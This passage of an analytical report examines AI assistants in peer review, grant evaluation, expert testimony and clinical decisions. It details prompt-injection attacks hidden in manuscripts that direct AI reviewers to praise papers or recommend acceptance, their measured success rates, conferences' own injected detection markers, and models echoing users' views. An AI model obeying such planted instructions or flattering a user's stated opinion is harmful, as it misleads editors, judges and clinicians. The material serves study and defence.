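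The strongest argument for accepting some correlation is that AI reviews may be better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good reports, as judged by editors and authors, from well-paid human experts. They concluded that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons that disagree with each other. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in a medical journal. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

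Improving each review doesn't guarantee a better panel. Averaging five independent reviews reduces the error variance to one-fifth of a single reviewer's. If the correlation between reviewers' errors (rho) is 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths, so the assistant would have to cut each reviewer's own variance by two-thirds to break even. That is a large reduction, although an excellent assistant might achieve it. A conference can also get the benefit of AI while keeping the human reviews more independent. King and Worthington report that AAAI-26, another AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. This confines the AI's errors to one report, as long as the human reviewers write theirs without it.

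### Hidden text in manuscripts

Authors have known for some time that AI may be reading their papers. In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, suggested on social media that researchers who got harsh reviews from language models could hide guidance for the models in their manuscripts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* suggests that this post may have started the practice.

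In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden such instructions, in white or tiny type, in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post manuscripts. The researchers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. This is the prompt injection already described, but it targets a reviewer's chatbot instead of a judge's.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for stock phrases on 7 July and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts, one more than the original report. Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a plan for the whole review, with instructions to praise the paper's novelty, depth, experiments and practical impact and to list only trivial weaknesses, such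 as figure formatting. This type is probably the most dangerous, because a report with four strengths and four small complaints looks like an ordinary favourable review.

Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but he treats 18 as a lower bound. An author needs the hidden text only while reviewers have the file, and can delete it before posting the paper. Conference submissions are not public, so his search could find only papers whose authors had forgotten to delete it.

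Some authors admitted that the hidden text was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use chatbots, and by that author's account the text was meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules.

Lin replies that a real trap would not help the person who sets it. An author could tell the model to review a completely different paper, which would expose a careless reviewer without improving the author's chances. Every prompt he found favoured the author, which seems to weaken the defence that they were traps. An author who receives a glowing report also has little reason to tell the editor that a machine wrote it, so such a trap would rarely catch anyone. Lin still doesn't accuse every author of calculated fraud. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests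 that people copied them from one another, and he calls their use a questionable research practice, a category that does not require proof of intent.

Hidden prompts might do some good. Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, built an economic model in which reviewers choose between reading a paper themselves and handing it to an AI system. If journals detect manipulation some of the time, only authors with weak papers risk it. A detected prompt is then evidence that the paper is weak, and the threat of manipulation pushes reviewers to do some of the reading themselves. But this benefit appears only when AI reviews are easy to produce and not accurate enough. Once they are moderately good, strict detection works better. The argument supports keeping reviewers unsure what a file contains, which a journal could do itself without letting authors prompt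 the AI for favourable reviews.

By November 2026, hidden prompts had also turned up in published papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one such paper, in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Taylor & Francis retracted it after its authors, from a Chinese university, confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer in the text. A retraction like this shows that someone tried to manipulate the review and that the journal's checks missed the prompt, but not that the prompt got the paper accepted.

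### How well the instructions work on AI reviewers

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, a preprint by Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), reports 5,600 experiments on how hidden prompts affect AI reviews. The manuscripts came from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and were all published before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

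The larger version of the study, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, produced higher figures. According to Search Engine Journal, the researchers ran 100 papers through both assistants, with five types of instruction in three positions and five repeats, which gave 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task, or to send the reviewer to an outside web address each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both assistants. The success rate depends on the mix of instructions, so neither 78% nor 98% should be treated as a constant.

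A reviewer who asks a model only whether a paper is good is easier to mislead with a hidden prompt than one who asks for the paper's three worst problems. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden prompts did not change its output. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* describes an informal test in which Perplexity repeated a hidden prompt's praise in its own review. ChatGPT identified the manuscript as one of those in the news and called the prompt an integrity violation, but its review became much more enthusiastic after the testers slightly reworded the prompt.

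An author may be able to sway an AI reviewer without hiding anything in the paper. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had abstracts reworded without changing the science. The strongest version of this attack succeeded about 38% of the time and raised acceptance ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. Rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a ten-page paper, and it worked without the author knowing which model would review the paper.

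This is the same persuadability problem as in the legal experiments. It may be worse here, because a journal has no opposing party that can reword its side too. Editors can search for white text, but a reworded abstract looks like legitimate editing. Gal warns that inflated AI reviews could move editors from rejection towards acceptance. How often that happens depends on how much editors rely on the AI review.

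### What the conferences did

Machine-learning conferences have acted earlier and more harshly than most journals, perhaps because their members understand the tools and have too many papers to review. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the output. It said it would reject without review any paper with extensive undisclosed use.

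ICML, another large conference, divided its 2026 reviewers into two groups. One could use language models to understand papers and polish reviews. The other had chosen or agreed not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then tested whether the second group complied.

The organisers used prompt injection themselves. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never write both by accident. Staff also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text. The organisers later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly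 flagged even one review in this group.

The markers exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had promised not to use a language model. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. It rejected the papers because a submission could depend on a designated author reviewing honestly in return, and 398 of the 506 reviewers had that role. Any co-authors lost their paper too, a severe penalty for people who may not have known about the violation. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may also collect the names of people who break its ethics rules and give them to other conferences or journals on request.

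The 1% is a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues write that the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period and probably caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the model the PDF and pasted its answer into the form. They did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. Their result shows that some reviewers broke a promise, but it does not measure how many papers got a wrong decision because of it.

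Shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the organisers' hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A dishonest author could have used the same weakness, although a model might follow a harmless request to include a stock phrase more readily than an order to change its verdict.

NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, adopted a similar scheme for its December 2026 conference. It hid instructions in the papers telling chatbots to use phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the text when he converted a PDF to Word. He rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted the prompt, but withdrew the accusation after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.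 The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who marked it down without mentioning the text would not have received that message.

Auer also objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. At least the organisers' markers, unlike the authors' prompts, don't help anyone's paper. A conference could prevent mistakes like Auer's by telling all reviewers in advance that files may contain its markers and asking them to report any hidden text before scoring the paper. That would warn some cheats, but ICML caught hundreds of them after the method became public.

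### Grant applications

Funding agencies face the same incentives with more money at stake, and a failed applicant has a stronger claim to know how the agency decided. Authors can often send a rejected paper to another journal, which is a partial remedy, but a national science agency may be the only realistic source of money for a project.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for an agency whose AI model scores grant applications before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to them, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had declared.

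When an application arrives, the software first records a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if the file does. It then strips out invisible text and metadata, records a hash of the cleaned version, and logs anything suspicious. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor hashes the model, scoring rules and standing instructions that the agency has loaded, and signs the result. An outside auditor can compare this signed result with the agency's previously published list of approved versions. Finally, the system signs the evaluation so that any later change to the score can be detected.

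This would make several attacks by insiders much harder. An official could not secretly raise a friend's score after the evaluation or substitute a more lenient model, and an auditor could check how the software had cleaned the file. It would also leave a trace that attacks on judgement usually lack, because the record links the applicant's submission to the model's input and output.

The proposal is weaker against applicants. Bicakci argues that someone who can't observe the model can't systematically exploit it, but Gal's abstracts scored higher after being rewritten without knowledge of the reviewing model. Secrecy may reduce that advantage without removing it. Bicakci acknowledges that the cleaning step can't catch every hidden instruction, and it also doesn't remove persuasive visible text.

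Bicakci notes that the signatures show that the approved model processed the recorded input, not that the model is fair or the scoring rules are sensible. The safeguard against a biased model is the human panel, which sees the AI evaluation alongside the original application, makes the final decision and logs its disagreements. But if every member reads the same AI scores before forming a view, the panel provides fewer independent judgements. The agency could preserve more of that independence, and get a more accurate log of disagreements, by having members record their own scores first.

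### Expert witnesses who draft with an assistant

Courts let expert witnesses give opinions on matters the judge doesn't understand, which ordinary witnesses generally can't do. The expert must have relevant knowledge and a reliable method, but an opinion drafted by an AI assistant can reach the court without relying on either. For example, an expert might ask the assistant to draft a section on the literature, see that its conclusions roughly match what she believes, and sign the report. The court then receives claims she has never checked, presented under her qualifications.

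In the best-known example, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law against deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) in elections. Its attorney general submitted a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Opposing lawyers could not find one of the articles he cited. Hancock then admitted that he had used GPT-4o in drafting and that the declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained that he had left himself a note to add a citation, and that the model had apparently responded to the note by generating one.

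Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock had not meant to mislead anyone, but excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She wrote that his use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also suggested that lawyers may need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to check it. Hancock stood by his opinions, and they may well have been right. But a court relies on an expert because it can't judge the substance itself, so it has little other basis for accepting his opinions once it stops trusting his care.

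An assistant can also introduce errors after the expert has finished. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic cited a real article in a declaration, and the company's lawyers used its assistant, Claude, to format the reference. Claude gave the article a wrong title and wrong authors, and the lawyers' check missed it. The judge struck out part of the declaration and held that the mistake damaged the credibility of the rest. The error resembles the fabricated citations in lawyers' briefs, but this document was signed by a witness.

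Judges may admit testimony from an expert who has used a chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York considered whether an expert could testify about a tool whose head had come off its handle. After writing his report, the expert had asked ChatGPT how best to attach such a head, and its answer matched his opinion. The judge let him testify because he had based his opinion on long experience and had formed it before he asked. That seems right, since the chatbot could not have produced an opinion he already held. Its agreement added very little support, however, because assistants tend to agree with the person asking.

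### What cross-examination can reveal

Cross-examination is the traditional test of an expert. The opposing lawyer asks what she read, how she got from the evidence to the conclusion, and what would change her mind. These questions are still good at exposing an expert who has signed something she doesn't understand. She may be unable to describe a study she cites, repeat a calculation or say why she rejected another explanation. If the engineer from the earlier example never considered the badly built extension, asking her about it will show the judge how thin her analysis of the cracks was.

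The lawyer can also ask about the assistant. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his figures but could not remember what he had typed or explain how the tool worked. The judge put a similar calculation to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, all around $950,000, that differed by well under 1%. The differences were too small to matter much, but they showed that nobody could reproduce the expert's check exactly. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the other side can challenge its reliability. A proposed US evidence rule would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert.

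Questioning can't test the model's reasoning in the same way. The expert can explain only why she finds the answer convincing, and asking the model would only produce another explanation. Saved prompts and replies would help more, because they could show that she asked a leading question or left out a warning. But she may not have kept them, and US federal rules generally protect an expert's draft reports from disclosure, so her side could argue that the chats are part of the drafting.

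An expert who studies the assistant's argument until she can defend it is even harder to expose, because she may answer every question fluently and honestly. In one sense she has done what the court wants, since the reasoning is now hers and the lawyer can attack it on its merits. The remaining danger is that the assistant left something out. If its summary of the research omitted two studies that contradict her, she can't mention them, and she will still be sincerely confident in her conclusion.

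If an assistant leaves two studies out of an expert witness's preparation, the opposing expert should know about them and can tell his own side's lawyer what to ask. He gives the court an independent view, as a second reviewer does for an editor. But if he prepared with the same assistant and it left out the same studies, neither the witness nor the lawyer questioning her will know they exist. Although the judge will see two experts, they provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent experts if their errors correlate at 0.5.

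## Checks that help people catch a wrong answer

When two experts have prepared with the same assistant, a judge can do little to restore their independence. Courts, hospitals and journals have more control over how each person uses an assistant. They can have people write down their own view before consulting the assistant, show them the source passage for each claim, or give the file to a second reader. These measures all take time, and some mostly make people doubt the assistant more, whether it is right or wrong.

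People who doubt every answer accept fewer wrong ones but also reject more right ones. Suppose a warning leads people to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 10 more of every 100 right ones. Assume that rejecting a wrong answer leads to a correct decision and rejecting a right answer leads to a mistaken one. If half the answers are wrong, as in some experiments, the warning corrects 15 decisions in 100 and spoils 5. If only 5% are wrong, it corrects 1.5 and spoils 9.5. A warning that improves decisions in an experiment could therefore make them worse in an ordinary office, if wrong answers are rarer there.

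A useful check would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so researchers testing a check have to count both kinds of error. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study that counted both among 34 clinicians, most of them nurses. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, although the 112 includes 26 missing responses.

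### Writing down a view first

Doctors can anchor on an AI system's output and then look for evidence that confirms it, according to *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the output has something to compare it with. Barot thinks this order suits independent judgement, but warns that people may find it hard to change a decision they have already made.

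In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians who could see the AI's opinion from the start scored 85%, and the 43 who gave their own answers before consulting it scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat the 75% that physicians reached with ordinary resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine points.

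These results don't show which order works better when the advice is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%. With advice that good, anything that makes people follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores.

Another study suggests that writing down an answer first protects people only partly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with passages from its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had started right and the AI was wrong. No physician saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether that order would have been worse.

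The person also has to keep her view out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same weakness in newer models. A judge who includes her provisional view in the prompt may therefore get an answer that only appears to confirm it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests starting with a neutral prompt and recording the person's and the AI's opinions before either is shown the other's, but does not test this.

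### Prompts that make people stop and think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a delay before the answer appears or a question the user must answer before continuing. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that three such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing explanations alone. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. This would be a problem for a hospital, because the people who most need the interruption may benefit least.

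According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the forcing designs in the experiment also made people rely less on correct predictions. The overall results of people who used these designs did not differ significantly from those of people working without AI.

Later work has been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, some did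 both, and some did neither.

Participants who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, which seems too generous. In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group even had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, so user ratings are a poor guide to whether a prompt works.

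These results justify trying a short prompt, but not relying on it. A question tied to the case, such as "Which page would show that a supervisor knew?", at least gives the judge a reason to check the file. A general question, such as "Have you considered whether this may be wrong?", can become another formality.

### Warnings, training and confidence scores

Warnings are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work alone. Everett and colleagues reminded their physicians that the AI could make mistakes, but had no group without the reminder, so they could not measure its effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course, but it had no untrained group, so it could not measure the effect of the training. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and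 Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring suppliers to make users aware of automation bias while doing too little about the design and working conditions that contribute to it.

A warning about the specific answer on the screen seems more promising than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each case, both based on the average rating from three other language models.

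The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), even though both groups had received training. This is the best evidence here for a measure that professionals could use immediately. But half the advice was wrong, so some of the gain could have come from general doubt about the advice, which would do more harm than good where errors are rare. The trial also tested the accuracy reminder and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which of them helped.

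An attack could defeat the traffic light more easily than the planted errors did. Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, so nothing in the cases misled the three rating models. If a litigant doctors an exhibit, every model that reads it may accept the same false fact, which would turn the light green.

An assistant can also show uncertainty by giving no answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that people who consider themselves experts will accept more advice if the assistant stays silent when it is unsure, because they have less advice to weigh. The argument doesn't extend to novices, who want help most on unfamiliar problems. Silence is useful only if the assistant is unsure about the answers it would get wrong. In the overtime case, the assistant could be entirely confident about a timeline that omits the supervisor's email.

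### Showing the passage behind each claim

Many legal and medical tools show a source beside each claim so that the reader can check it without searching. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A source beside the claim can meet that condition, because the reader checks one paragraph instead of reading four hundred pages.

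Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each passage supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no passage seemed to support it, physicians whose first answer was right kept that answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When a passage did seem to support the AI's wrong answer, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23. When the AI was right, physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one in 77% of cases if a passage seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did.

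These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign good and bad passages at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the study gives one practical rule, which is that readers should distrust an answer when none of the sources support it. The AI was right on 66% of those questions, compared with 93% where at least one source seemed to support its answer.

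A source that seems to support an answer needs a closer look, because it may concern the same subject without supporting the claim. Suppose an assistant writes that an employer's managers knew of no unpaid work, and cites a page of the staff handbook that requires approval for overtime. The page is real, but it would read the same if every manager had known. A judge can catch this by asking whether the source could contain the same passage if the claim were false. Checking cited passages will not show her evidence that the assistant left out, such as an email.

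### A second assistant or a second person

A second assistant could argue against the first one's answer. Everett and colleagues built a similar check into their system, which compared the physician's view with its own and criticised both. Physicians who used it improved significantly, whereas those in an earlier trial of an ordinary language model, with the same cases and scoring, did not. The criticism may have helped, but so may experience with AI, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. The system also failed to show the comparison in a tenth of the cases where the physician answered first.

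An opposing assistant that raises four confident objections to every answer, including correct ones, has the same weakness as a general warning. It would help to ask it for pages instead of arguments. A request to "list every page that suggests a manager knew about unpaid work" gives the judge pages she can open, and an empty list takes up little of her time. The opposing assistant should start from the original documents, because it can't identify what the timeline leaves out if it sees only the timeline.

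A second human reader costs far more but can bring knowledge that neither assistant has. Barot describes a way to limit the cost, in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a third party settles only their disagreements, ideally without knowing which view is the AI's. In the earlier invented example of 100 cases, assuming each had two possible answers, the person and the AI disagreed in 45. The person was right in 15 of those and the AI in 30. A third reader who picked the right side 80% of the time would keep 12 of the 15 correct human answers, twice as many as were kept when people could simply follow the AI. Total accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%.

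Those 45 extra readings may be more than a court can manage. The cases where the person and the AI disagree are also likely to be harder than average. If the third reader were right on only 60% of them, total accuracy would fall to 77%, although the third reader would still keep 9 of the 15 correct human answers. The arrangement can't catch the 5 cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake.

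### One filing, step by step

In the overtime case, the clerk could start by comparing the text in the employer's files with the visible pages to look for hidden words, and by storing the originals unchanged.

The judge then reads both sides' briefs and writes a short, dated note, which she does not share with the assistant. She writes that the worker's claim probably fails unless a manager knew about the unpaid work, and that messages from supervisors would be the best evidence of this. Identifying that evidence matters more than recording her provisional view, because she then knows what to look for.

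Next, she asks for a timeline with page references. The clerk opens the page cited for each important statement, which catches false statements but not omissions. To look for omissions, he runs an ordinary word search of the file for the supervisors' names. It finds 30 messages, and the timeline cites 4 of them. He reads the other 26 and finds the email on page 212.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes several radiologists who follow a similar routine. They look at the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and return to the X-ray. If the AI reports a finding they didn't expect, they look again before accepting or dismissing it.

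If the assistant helps with the ruling, someone opens every cited case in a legal database and reads the passage it is cited for. This would catch cases that don't exist and real cases that don't support the point. The court also keeps the judge's note, the name and version of the tool, the prompts and answers, and a line on what changed after the check. An appeal court or an investigator could then see that the timeline omitted the email and that the judge found it.

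### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A judge should read the briefs and someone should open the authorities even without an assistant, so only the extra steps count against the time saved. If screening takes 5 minutes and each of the 26 messages takes half a minute, the extra work comes to 18 minutes. Judge Rodriguez's clerks would need 30 to 60 minutes to prepare a timeline by hand, so the assistant would save 12 to 42 minutes. A messier file could easily eliminate that saving.

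The measured times come from medicine and are less encouraging. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who gave their own answer first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the earlier trial with an ordinary model, physicians took 519 seconds with it and 565 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these trials can't establish that either practice saves or adds time. If the differences were real, the 57 seconds added by answering first would exceed the 46 seconds saved by using the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer.

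The objection is therefore partly right. For a short case that a person could decide alone in ten minutes, an assistant with proper checks may save no time, so it is useful only if it improves the decision. It could save more time on a long file, because the person can check selected pages without reading them all.

Too much checking can also lead people to stop using the AI's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found weighing AI advice so burdensome that they stopped using the advice in their final judgements. A court could reserve the full sequence of checks for facts that decide a contested claim and for a random sample of routine cases, so that a party can't predict which files will get only a light check.

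### Testing the whole process with planted errors

A court can test its checks by planting known errors in test cases and counting how many reach the final decision. It can plant them in the source documents, which tests the assistant and the people together, or in the assistant's output, which tests only the people. The cases should be as messy as real ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice that included 101 generalist physicians, used consultation cases that kept their uncertainty, missing context and distractions.

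Suppose a court plants 50 errors and its staff adopt 12. The adoption rate is 24%, but 50 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 37%. The total also hides which checks failed. The 12 might break down like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 1 |
| False statement about the record | 15 | 2 |
| Missing evidence | 15 | 9 |

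This court checks its citations well but rarely looks for omissions, so another lecture on fake citations would waste time. The test also needs many outputs without errors, to show how often staff reject sound ones.

If the court then introduces a new check and staff adopt 6 of another 50 planted errors, the rate halves to 12%, but the drop could still be due to chance. The court would need about 160 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. It would need more if a few people handled all the cases, because one careless clerk can account for many of the failures.

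The share of test cases that contain errors also affects the result. Raji and Liu model a judge who relies less on an algorithm as she sees it make more mistakes. If half the test cases contain an error, people may become much more careful than they are at work, and the court will overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Planting a few errors among many ordinary cases over several weeks gives a more realistic estimate.

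Testers can't announce each planted error without ruining the test, which makes consent difficult. Chanda and colleagues obtained written consent, but their invitations didn't disclose that some of the AI's answers were wrong. An employer has more power over its staff than a researcher has over volunteers, so it shouldn't treat silence as consent. It could tell staff that tests will take place in the next three months, let them decline, and explain every planted error afterwards. It should also promise not to use individual results to discipline them, or staff will have a reason to hide the errors they accepted.

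Nobody should plant an error in a live case, because a false fact could remain in the file after the test and make someone lose a claim or get the wrong drug. Even harmless markers can cause problems, as when a NeurIPS reviewer blamed a paper's authors for text the organisers had hidden. Closed cases are safer if staff work on copies in a separate system that can't issue orders or prescriptions, and one person keeps a list of the planted errors and removes them afterwards.

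For live work, the court can recheck a random sample of signed orders against the original files. This would find real errors in time to correct some of them, but it can't replace tests with planted errors, because nobody knows how many real errors the recheck missed.

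## Laws, court rules and security standards

Courts that test their staff with planted errors usually do so by choice. The rules that bind courts, suppliers and litigants each tend to cover one part of the process: the document, the assistant that reads it, the explanation the assistant gives, or the moment when a person accepts the answer. Different rules also bind different people. Under a rule against hidden text, a court can punish the litigant who filed it, but the rule won't stop a supplier from slanting the assistant or a judge from signing a draft unread.

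### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique is meant to distort someone's behaviour, or actually distorts it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to someone other than the person influenced, so the ban could cover a system that deceives a judge and costs a worker his wages.

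The supplier imagined earlier, who adds statistics and page references to make every assessment that favours employers more convincing, might well break this rule. A regulator would still have to show that the explanations changed judges' decisions and that the workers' losses were significant. That would be easier to show across thousands of claims than in one.

The ban is harder to apply to a litigant who hides white text in an exhibit. It covers people who sell an AI system, put it into service or use it, and the Act defines a professional user as someone who uses a system under their own authority. The litigant has no authority over the court's AI assistant. He has tampered with someone else's system, which is a matter for procedural or criminal law.

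The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National authorities received their enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to set up those authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) therefore notes that in practice enforcement can begin once a country has set up its authorities.

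Since the same date, suppliers of chatbots and similar systems have had to tell people that they are interacting with AI. This does little for the parties to a lawsuit, because the judge is the one who interacts with the assistant, and she already knows it is AI.

### Court assistants as high-risk systems

The Act imposes its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The list also covers tools used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, so an AI arbitrator offered in the EU would probably count as high-risk.

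The Act's treatment of a tool that only writes timelines is less certain. The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. A supplier could argue that a timeline is such preparation, but the argument is weak if the judge relies on the timeline to learn what the file contains, because an omission can then decide the case.

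The classification also depends on the purpose the supplier intended. A judge who opens a general chatbot on her personal account may be using a tool that its supplier never offered for judicial work. A court that officially adopted the same chatbot for that work might take on the supplier's duties. The assistants that lawyers, journal reviewers and the parties' experts use are mostly outside the judicial category.

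For systems that qualify as high-risk, the EU AI Act covers more of the attack route than most frameworks. Suppliers must make these systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter their output, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also build in automatic logging and give users enough information to interpret the output. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone affected by a decision may also ask what role the system played in it.

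Courts do not have to meet the main high-risk duties yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500 explains that the dates moved because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being finished.

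A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline even if their design stays the same. The original Act set that deadline at 2 August 2030, so a court could keep using an unchanged assistant for several years.

Regulators will also find it easier to act against suppliers than against courts. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, and the Act forbids market inspectors from interfering with judges' judicial work. This rule protects judicial independence, but it leaves mostly appeal courts to review how a judge used an AI assistant.

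### A legal duty to stay aware of a bias

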